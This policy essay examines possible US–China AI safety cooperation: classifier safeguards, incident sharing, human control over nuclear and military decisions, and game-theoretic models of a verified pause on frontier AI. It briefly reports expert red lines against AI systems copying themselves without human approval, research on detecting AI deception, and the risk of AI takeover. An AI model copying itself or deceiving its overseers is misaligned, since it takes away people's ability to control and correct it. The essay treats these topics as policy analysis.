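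Cybersecurity is a harder place to start, although it is on the Brookings list. Under the June 2026 executive order, US agencies are developing a classified benchmark to decide which models need special review. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about US cyber operations. American officials could describe how they organize such a review, but not the level of ability that triggers it.

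Safeguards against biological misuse may be an easier subject, because neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. The United States also has related experience with nuclear safeguards. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and the company then developed a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous nuclear content, and are sharing the method with other American developers through an industry forum, Asia Society reports.

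Experts could explain in the same general terms where a biological classifier sits in a system, how often it blocks legitimate research and how to test it. They should not share a list of the tricks that get past it or its training examples, which would amount to a guide to the most dangerous questions. A classifier does little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. For those models, experts could more usefully discuss how to keep the most dangerous biological material out of the training data.

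A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on technical standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defenses secret, as countries already do with international standards for cryptographic equipment. The benefit would be small today because most leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download their weights. The benefit would grow if Beijing began to withhold its strongest models. Intelligence agencies in both countries would probably resist, since better protection would also hinder their own spying.

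**Incident reports.** Reviewing past incidents carries less risk than sharing alerts about live ones, because the developer has had time to fix the flaw. Kyle Chan, who calls this approach "selective sharing," suggests that the two sides could start with incidents that are already public. RAND notes that all three Chinese AI regulations in force by early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still debating how to design it. The United States could learn from Chinese officials which reports proved useful and which only created paperwork.

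Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, partly hoping to detect deception that ordinary tests miss. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies short of chips. But researchers publish much of this work, so Chinese laboratories can read it without any government exchange. Officials would add little by discussing published papers and would have trouble predicting which unpublished finding might improve a model's design. Scientists can discuss this subject better at ordinary conferences.

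Bucknall and colleagues also rate verification research as well suited to cooperation between rivals. A method for confirming how much computing a developer used in a training run, for example, doesn't show anyone how to build a better model. If both countries help design the method, both are more likely to accept its results. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would make it harder for a partner to secretly build in a way to cheat. This research would be most useful if the two governments later wanted a limit. MacCarthy and Schonander omit it from their list, which makes sense for their modest aims but would leave Washington less prepared if those aims changed.

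### Who has to be in the room

Accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. Asia Society faults both sides for running the channel through generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, without the institutions that know how to test frontier models. Both descriptions probably arose because Chhabra and Center, who led the American side, specialized in technology policy. But that expertise is different from experience testing models, and nobody with authority over frontier models was there to carry the work forward after the change of administration.

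Trade negotiators with access to both presidents took over the talks in 2026, but the talks still lacked technical expertise. In either country, few people know how to test models and also have the authority to make policy, a problem Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap."

| Function | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
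| Clearing models for release | No agency with a clear legal mandate | Cyberspace Administration |
| Intelligence and cybersecurity | NSA; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission; industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | Treasury, which leads the dialogue; State Department | Foreign Ministry; He Lifeng's trade team |

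CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. But it cannot order companies to do anything, and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while the administration implemented the executive order. Chinese officials who heard a CAISI scientist describe American practice would therefore have reason to wonder whether it would change within a month.

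China has no agency equivalent to CAISI. Asia Society describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, as a network of existing institutes. It looks like a natural partner for CAISI, but the network itself does not test models. Several members do, but one of those with the most testing ability, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but cannot direct the regulators, security services or planners who control AI at home.

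One rumored solution was for China to send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Cai has a senior post on the Communist Party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration, so he could warn Xi directly. MacCarthy and Schonander worry that his presence would make the meeting political. That risk seems worth taking if he opened the meeting and then left the specialists to work, since specialists without senior authorization may be afraid to say anything useful.

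The best arrangement would therefore have two levels. Bessent and a Chinese official of similar rank would approve the topics and what each side may disclose. A smaller group would then meet every month or two, with CAISI and Energy Department scientists on one side and the Shanghai laboratory and the Cyberspace Administration's technical staff on the other. Developers would have to advise both groups because much of the knowledge is theirs. This fits a proposal by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, that the governments announce a working group, with a date for its first meeting, to share how each uses testing. Asia Society argues that the NSA should stay out at first. The NSA understands the risks well, but Chinese officials are unlikely to speak freely about software flaws to an agency whose job includes exploiting them.

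### What unofficial talks have produced

Specialists from the two countries already know each other through Track 2 talks, which are unofficial meetings among scholars, companies and former officials. The longest-running series on AI and security, held by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security center, began in October 2019 and continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

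Their most concrete product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. They published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It does not require anyone to use the same definition, but it helps officials see in advance where the two sides use the same word differently. The two governments could have benefited from that help in September, when they could not agree on a common term even for AI.

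The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. Participants have included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in the blog's annual essay contest, counts five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Participants at a later session in Venice recommended research on verification, and those in Shanghai in July 2025 discussed deception by AI systems.

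These talks have produced agreement among experts, but the evidence that they changed government policy is circumstantial. The strongest example is from China, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the July 2025 session and published its framework with red lines the same month, sixteen months after the Beijing statement. The scientists may well have influenced the framework, but American companies had already published frameworks built on similar thresholds, so the laboratory could have taken the idea from them.

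The incident channel is a weaker case. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called for stronger communication about major AI incidents, citing years of unofficial talks. The two governments agreed to a channel in September, but Washington made the formal proposal and many other people had suggested something similar, so it is hard to give the Tsinghua talks much of the credit.

On the American side, China Focus finds no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. The people who attend Track 2 meetings generally have little contact with those who advise Congress on competition with China. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, so their views have a better chance of reaching officials, but it is harder for Americans to know whether those views are independent.

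An official channel can carry the approval of China's leaders, which scholars cannot provide. Chan said at the October event that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China," China Daily reported. Track 2 groups can still do preparatory work, such as drafting a shared reporting form or comparing two tests of the same risk, for officials to take up when they are ready. Washington could make this easier by inviting CAISI staff to observe, since Asia Society says American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

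### Delay and intelligence gathering

Some critics expect Beijing to use the talks to delay American measures while Chinese companies catch up. Safety in parallel offers some protection, because neither government postpones anything while waiting for the other. Sheehan would also end the talks if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety promises for chips. Washington has sometimes delayed trade restrictions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, and it could be tempted to do so again to protect the dialogue. But the talks under way in November did not stop it from tightening chip access.

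The talks could also delay more important action, because officials who meet every few months can say they are dealing with the danger even if no laboratory changes what it does. To guard against this, the governments could agree to review the exchange after a year by asking developers in both countries which tests they had added or improved because of it. If the developers could name none, more meetings of the same kind would be hard to justify, and the argument for a binding limit would be stronger.

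Both sides will certainly try to use the talks to gather intelligence on each other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing will expect the same in return. Which side learns more depends on the subject. American laboratories know more about testing frontier models, so the United States has more to lose in technical discussions. Chinese companies publish less about their safety practices, so Americans would learn more from hearing how those companies test their models and who can stop a release.

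Even a delegation's questions can reveal its weaknesses. Asking repeatedly about one kind of test shows that the delegation has trouble with that test, or that its own model recently failed it. Each government should clear its questions as well as its papers before a meeting, and let specialists depart from this cleared material only on subjects that both sides have approved. This would make the first few meetings stiff, but scientists would say even less if they feared prosecution for an improvised answer.

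## Keeping humans in command of nuclear and other military decisions

Military use is the only area of AI in which leaders of both countries have stated a common rule. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Neither rule is legally binding, and neither government has explained what the human would have to do.

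### The Lima statement

Washington adopted the nuclear rule for itself before asking Beijing to accept it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of US nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. American officials put similar language into a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it by November because some governments were reluctant to endorse it.

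They also hoped for a commitment from Xi when he met Biden that month in Woodside, California. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides did not even set up formal discussions on the subject, and Sullivan was left to keep talking with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official. *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that Beijing saw little value in a promise that would require nothing new of Washington, and that it may have distrusted the idea simply because a rival proposed it.

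China held back again in September 2024, when 60 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that called for human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 2024), even though the text set no penalties for violations (Fortune, 2024).

Two months later, on November 16, Xi and Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Seoul text covered everything connected with nuclear use, but the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, which may be why Beijing could accept it. When reporters asked Sullivan whether China's position had changed, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside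 and had it now.

The one-sentence statement had therefore taken at least a year of high-level diplomacy. Nobody signed it, and each government published it in its own account of the meeting. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI and called the statement a basic principle to build on. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he replied, "No, obviously not," according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

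According to the American account, the presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) omitted this commitment. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included it. So Beijing has not necessarily rejected a point just because a Chinese account omits it.

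### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

The evidence for the wider rule is much thinner. Bessent described it in a CNBC interview on November 20, 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and worded it three ways. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved."

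The three wordings set different rules. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. Bessent's first wording seems to forbid that, but the other two would allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. He presumably meant the narrower rule, because neither country's navy is likely to give up defenses that have only seconds to work.

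Xinhua's account of the same meeting mentions no rule about military decisions. It says only that Xi urged keeping AI under human control in general, not that the two men agreed to do so. Given what happened after Lima, the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But at Lima both governments published the nuclear sentence themselves, and an American treasury secretary's televised account of a conversation cannot commit the Chinese military.

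| Statement | What it covers | What humans must do | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 (Lawfare) | Actions critical to informing or carrying out a nuclear decision | Stay "in the loop" | United States |
| Seoul, September 2024 (GZERO Media) | All actions concerning nuclear use | Keep control and be involved | 60 countries, not including China |
| Lima, November 2024 (The White House) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control | United States and China |
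| Shenzhen, November 2026 (AsiaOne) | Major military operations | Be involved | Both, according to Bessent |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Xinhua) | AI in general | Keep control | Xi urged it |

### Deciding and approving

"Involved" is a weaker word than "control." A person who controls a strike can examine the evidence, consider alternatives and refuse. Someone who only presses a button after a computer has found the target, identified it and chosen the weapon is still involved. That arrangement also has a human in the loop, but the person may do no more than approve the computer's choices.

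The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows how quickly militaries can approve strikes. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

At that average rate, one commander could not have examined each strike personally, so any real judgment had to come from subordinates or from earlier planning. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. If fifty officers had been on duty at all times, each would have had more than an hour per target, and militaries usually prepare many of their opening targets before a war starts.

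During the war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

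Machine error has not been proven in the Minab strike. But if a person approved the strike, as Amodei's general description implies, it complied with the rule that Bessent announced nine months later. Even a conscientious officer will probably approve an attack if the only information available is an old image labeled as a military site. Human involvement protects people only if the human has an independent way to discover that the machine or its data is wrong.

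### The systems that feed a nuclear decision

The same problem is more serious in a nuclear crisis. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and a leader might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to respond before it lands. A president cannot check the satellite data in that time, so he has to rely on the warning system's reports and on advisers who are reading the same reports.

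In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a rule requiring human control of only the launch decision would not have covered his job. If software had passed the alarm upward as confirmed, Soviet leaders would still have controlled that decision but might have made it on false information.

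The Lima sentence leaves out warning. The American policy of 2022 covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, so it arguably extends to warning. Lima covers only the decision, so China could comply while letting AI interpret every radar signal. This gap is becoming more important because, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is moving toward being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land.

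Banning AI from warning systems altogether would be a mistake, since AI might catch errors that tired people miss. A better rule would require a person to confirm an alarm against a second kind of sensor that does not depend on the same software. Targeting needs a similar rule, because a president who picks from a list of options drawn up by AI controls only the choice among them.

### Whether the pledges constrain anyone

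Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes an expert at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, who said before the Woodside meeting that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. China's year of reluctance shows that agreement was harder to get than he expected, but he was right that it would require little of leaders. Presidents and party leaders do not want to give up the power to start a nuclear war, least of all to a machine, and they can promise to keep it without cancelling a weapon or changing a procedure.

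Bessent said the Shenzhen rule had "nothing to do with competition," but that is true only while following it puts neither side at a disadvantage. If a rival's machines can choose and strike targets in seconds, waiting for a human gives the rival an advantage. The pressure to shorten or skip the human's part will be greatest in a war over Taiwan.

Outsiders could not easily tell if a government gave in to that pressure. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer read the evidence before approving a strike. A command system can look the same whether or not it requires human approval, and a government could change that setting in minutes. After the Woodside summit, Lawfare concluded that low trust and the difficulty of verification would delay even a shared view on nuclear command.

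The Pentagon has also resisted limits from a supplier. It banned the use of Claude after Anthropic insisted on guarantees about the terms of military use, according to *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay and runner-up in the China Focus blog's annual contest. If the Pentagon rejects a supplier's conditions, it is unlikely to let Beijing inspect how it approves strikes.

The same essay argues that Lima was useful. It describes the agreement as brief and non-binding, but ranks it above anything Washington and Beijing had achieved together on other common dangers since about 2009. That is an exaggeration, because they reached significant understandings on climate change in 2014 and 2023. Sullivan argues more convincingly that two nuclear powers that cannot agree on even the simplest principle have no basis for negotiating anything harder.

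A public rule can also help officials argue against automation within their own government. If a Chinese general proposed a system to retaliate automatically after an attack killed the leadership, an opponent could now point out that Xi has personally affirmed human control over nuclear use. An American officer could cite Biden's affirmation in the same way, although a later president need not feel bound by it. This influence is real but hard to observe, and it is strongest before anyone has built the system.

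On balance, the Lima pledge is a useful norm against letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that it has changed what either military does. The Shenzhen pledge is not yet even a norm, because Beijing has not stated it and Washington has not settled on its wording. Neither pledge is good evidence that the two countries could agree on anything as demanding as a cap.

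### Giving the pledge content

The easiest improvement would be for both governments to publish the same sentence about other military decisions, as they did about nuclear ones. Trump and Xi could do that in Miami. They would then need to define human involvement. A reasonable definition would require a named person who has the authority to refuse, sees the evidence behind a recommendation, and has a minimum time to study it. It should also cover what the system does if nobody answers, because a system that fires after thirty seconds of silence is under less human control than one that holds fire.

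Each military could put such definitions into published doctrine. The United States has some already, but they are loose. A Pentagon directive from January 2023 required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves open what is appropriate. China publishes much less about how it would make a nuclear decision. A government could publish one doctrine and practice another, but officers train according to the published one, so the government would have to mislead many of its own people.

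Either government could also look for faults in its own systems without waiting for the other. In a nuclear fail-safe review, a government searches its weapons, warning and command systems for ways that an accident, error or cyberattack could lead to an unintended launch. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security nonprofit, suggests the US reviews of 1990–1992 and 2022–2024 as templates for China. Such a review needs no treaty or verification, but Washington took several years and two administrations to carry out the recommendations of the earlier one. The government can keep the results secret, which makes a review acceptable to both militaries but means that a rival learns only that it took place.

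Exercises would provide better evidence. Each military could feed false alarms and wrong targets into its own drills and count how often officers caught them. If officers approved nearly every wrong target, their commanders would know that the officers had no real control. The two sides could then compare how they design such drills without revealing the scores, because an enemy could learn from them how easily it could fool the officers.

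When prevention fails, the two militaries need a way to ask each other what is happening. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officers met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. A Chinese statement in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) says the two sides discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account mentions AI.

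The two sides were trying to finish the memorandum before the Shenzhen summit, but disagreements within the US administration slowed the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by the Russian magazine Profil. During the summit, officers from both militaries met in Shanghai for their annual talks on sea and air safety and reviewed an existing memorandum on encounters between ships and aircraft, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). By early December, neither government had announced that the new memorandum had been signed.

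The memorandum would do more for human control if it covered AI explicitly. An American officer who saw a Chinese drone swarm turn toward a US ship could ask whether a person had ordered it, and a Chinese officer could answer that the swarm had malfunctioned. The China Focus essay goes further, proposing that each side notify the other of incidents in command systems that use AI. It predicts that both countries would comply without outside enforcement because both are vulnerable. That is too optimistic for nuclear command, since a government that reported a fault would reveal to its rival that its deterrent might not work. Starting with questions about drones and ships is more realistic.

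Even a signed memorandum could fail for political reasons. In Lima, both presidents affirmed the need to keep military channels open. Three days later, Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defense minister had refused to meet his American counterpart. The memorandum should therefore require duty officers to keep answering each other even when their ministers will not meet.

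## When restraint is in both countries' interest

The US and China can promise to keep humans in command of weapons without giving up much. But neither will accept a cap on frontier models unless it expects to gain more from the other's restraint than it loses from its own.

Enemies can sometimes agree to mutual restraint. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued this about nuclear weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes their view that a country's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition." Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. The early article *The Future of Arms Control* describes such cooperation as an extension of military strategy that does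 not necessarily mean fewer weapons.

An American official can therefore see China as a dangerous rival and still want an agreement with it, as long as the agreement leaves the United States better off than a race would.

### A game with two choices

Suppose each country can either restrain its development of frontier models or advance. The numbers in the table are invented and show how much each government values each outcome, with the American value first.

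| | China restrains | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 2 − 50q, 10 − 50q |
| **US advances** | 10 − 50q, 2 − 50q | 4 − 60q, 4 − 60q |

A country that advances alone gains a lead worth 10 and leaves its rival with 2. If both advance, they spend heavily and neither gets ahead, so each gets 4. Advancing also risks a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 50, whoever causes it. Its probability is q if one country advances and 1.2q if both do. The second country adds little risk because one reckless program already creates most of the danger.

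If China shows restraint, the United States gets 6 by doing the same and 10 − 50q by advancing, so restraint is better when q is above 8 percent. If China advances, the United States gets 2 − 50q by showing restraint and 4 − 60q by advancing, so restraint is better only when q is above 20 percent. China faces the same choices.

- Below 8 percent, each country advances whatever the other does. At 5 percent they end up with 1 each, although both would have had 6 if they had restrained.
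- From 8 to 20 percent, each restrains only if it trusts the other to. At 10 percent, restraint pays if a government sees at least an even chance that its rival will restrain. At 15 percent, one chance in eight is enough.
- Above 20 percent, each restrains regardless.

So trust decides the outcome only in the middle range. Suppose Washington thinks q is 5 percent and Beijing thinks it is 15 percent. Washington will advance even if it is certain Beijing will keep its word. Beijing will expect this and advance too, although it would have held back if its partner had shared its estimate. If Beijing thought q was 25 percent, it would hold back anyway, and Washington could advance without fearing a response. Shared beliefs about the risk therefore matter as much as trust.

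Neither government has published an estimate of q, though Trump's and Bessent's public remarks suggest that Washington's is low. An exchange on safety testing could bring the two estimates closer, but it might do so by lowering the higher one.

The thresholds also depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 500 instead of 50, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent. Someone who has extinction in mind might choose a number much larger than 500.

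Even at 5 percent, both countries would gain from an agreement they could enforce. A country that secretly advanced would get a payoff of 7.5 if nobody noticed, but only 1 if its rival caught it in time and resumed development. A 23 percent chance of being caught would make cheating worse than complying. The game leaves out what monitoring costs and how long a country has to respond.

### Plan A

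The most detailed proposal for an enforceable limit is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. *AI 2040* calls its scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, wants changes that might otherwise come in a single year to be spread over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal.

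Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how this would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both can audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts, they would pause and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

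The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can. By its estimates, inspectors would find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of winning at under 10 percent and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

A reader of the group's blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since slowing America could itself be a goal. This is a good objection because a government deciding whether to cheat compares a hidden project with honest compliance. If signing has already slowed the United States, the hidden project adds only expense and the risk of exposure. A low chance of winning is therefore not enough to prevent breakout, and the cheater must also expect to lose something if caught.

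### How long an agreement could hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds an economic model to test whether a pause like Plan A's could last. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other. Once AI can automate the engineering of AI systems, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. At full speed, getting from that point to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

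Gan's main example pauses for 36 months at the start of this dangerous stretch, while Plan A pauses for about five years near the end of it. The model therefore tests the logic behind Plan A without simulating the plan itself.

If the leader stopped while the follower kept going, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six. The follower at first makes 81 percent of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes.

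The 12 months the follower would need to catch up shrink during a mutual pause. Both countries' models stay frozen, but their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.61 months, and after two years in 5.74. By then the leader has less than half as long to discover a breakout and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

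Gan then assigns values to four outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the country that stays paused gets 0.6. Gan bases these values on assumptions about survival, strategic control, the cost of development and the chance of catastrophe. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. The values produce the same dilemma as the low-risk case in the simple game, because each country would advance without monitoring.

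An agreement needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but not so burdensome that either country would rather do without the agreement. A country that complies gets 2.5. A cheater gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and restarts, so a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating worth no more than complying. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing and will not accept a monitoring burden greater than that.

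Gan combines the two conditions in one inequality:

0.383 / w ≤ 1.5 / η

Here w is the response window in months, η is the cost of monitoring, and 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat (the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5). The left side is the number of findings per month inspectors need to be capable of to deter a breakout, and the right side is the number the countries are willing to pay for. When the window shrinks, inspectors must work more intensively to have the same 32 percent chance.

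With Gan's baseline cost of 27, monitoring costs as much as each country gains from the agreement when the window is 6.89 months, which is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost more than either country gains.

The table gives the last month in which an agreement can hold. The delay is the time a country needs to restart its own program after discovering a breakout.

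| Cost of monitoring | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Cannot start | Cannot start | Cannot start |

At double the cost, deterrence is affordable only if the follower's window is nearly 14 months, and that window is 12 months even on the first day. At half the cost and with no delay, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader will restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. For a five-year pause, the same equations give a limit of about three years even at half the cost, so cheaper monitoring alone would not keep an agreement in place until the end of Plan A's pause.

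Other terms could delay the limit. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and the baseline limit would move from month 18.9 to month 25.5. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the limit would come at month 10.9. A cap that also slowed the growth of computing would move the limit later.

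The baseline is too generous in treating a 32 percent chance of detection as enough. That chance deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Few defense ministries would accept that risk. Raising the chance of detection to 90 percent within the first 12-month window would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

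### What depends on the assumed payoffs

The window shrinks because computing power grows while models stay frozen, regardless of the payoffs. How fast it shrinks depends on Gan's assumptions about the follower's lag and the growth rate of computing power.

The critical window and all the dates in the table depend on the payoffs and on the assumed cost of monitoring. The result that doubling this cost rules out an agreement also depends on both. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence.

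The dates are very sensitive to the assumed level of danger. The main example uses milder risks than the scenario it comes from, in which a race from the start of the pause would end in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. Under the scenario's own risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost immediately.

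Gan also counts a follower as the winner once it overtakes the leader's frozen AI models. But in Gan's model, even a leader that did nothing until the pause ended would restart with far more computing power and still be the first to surpass the best human scientists. A breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's program.

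The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a sound basis for planning. The finding more likely to hold up is that an agreement can become harder to keep even while everyone obeys it. Even if an agreement meets both of Gan's conditions, the two countries may race because each expects the other to.

### A freeze seen from ahead and from behind

In Gan's simulations, a leader that paused alone for a year and used the time for safety research would cut the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, while a year-long mutual pause would cut it to 27 percent. The leader needs an agreement mainly because it cannot pause alone for longer without losing its lead. A mutual pause can last longer, and two years would cut the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish makes its rival's program harmless. If both programs run to completion, the risk after a two-year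 mutual pause is 79 percent.

The country ahead in AI also gives up the chance to extend its lead when it accepts restraint. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications available. Such a halt would end a race that China may be losing. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason to expect China to accept Plan A, since an "enforced tie" would favor it.

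Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that China would nearly catch up with the United States under Plan A, because companies would have to publish their algorithms and China's share of the world's computing power would grow. In the scenario, the United States has 80 percent of that computing power and China has 8 percent before the deal, but by 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 percent. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the danger of an AI takeover by more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance, but an American president might weigh the two differently.

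The follower has the opposite worry, that a freeze will make second place permanent. Gan assumes that an agreement leaves each country with the share of strategic control it would expect from a race. In the main example, the two countries split control equally. If the leader expects 60 percent, the follower gains less by cooperating and more by breaking out, and the agreement's limit moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Terms that protect the American lead would therefore give China more reason to cheat. Terms that offer China more than it could win in a race would make its compliance more likely, but would be harder to get approved in Washington.

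Waiting until the two countries are equal would not solve this. A follower six months behind but with as much computing as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No agreement between them could start at the baseline cost, though one could at half that cost. The American lead in computing gives Washington time to respond to a breakout, so it may be easier to agree on a limit before China closes that gap.

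### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that could begin without a treaty, called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country came close to an overwhelming advantage in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since all countries would expect this, none would seek one. The sabotage might start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centers as a last resort.

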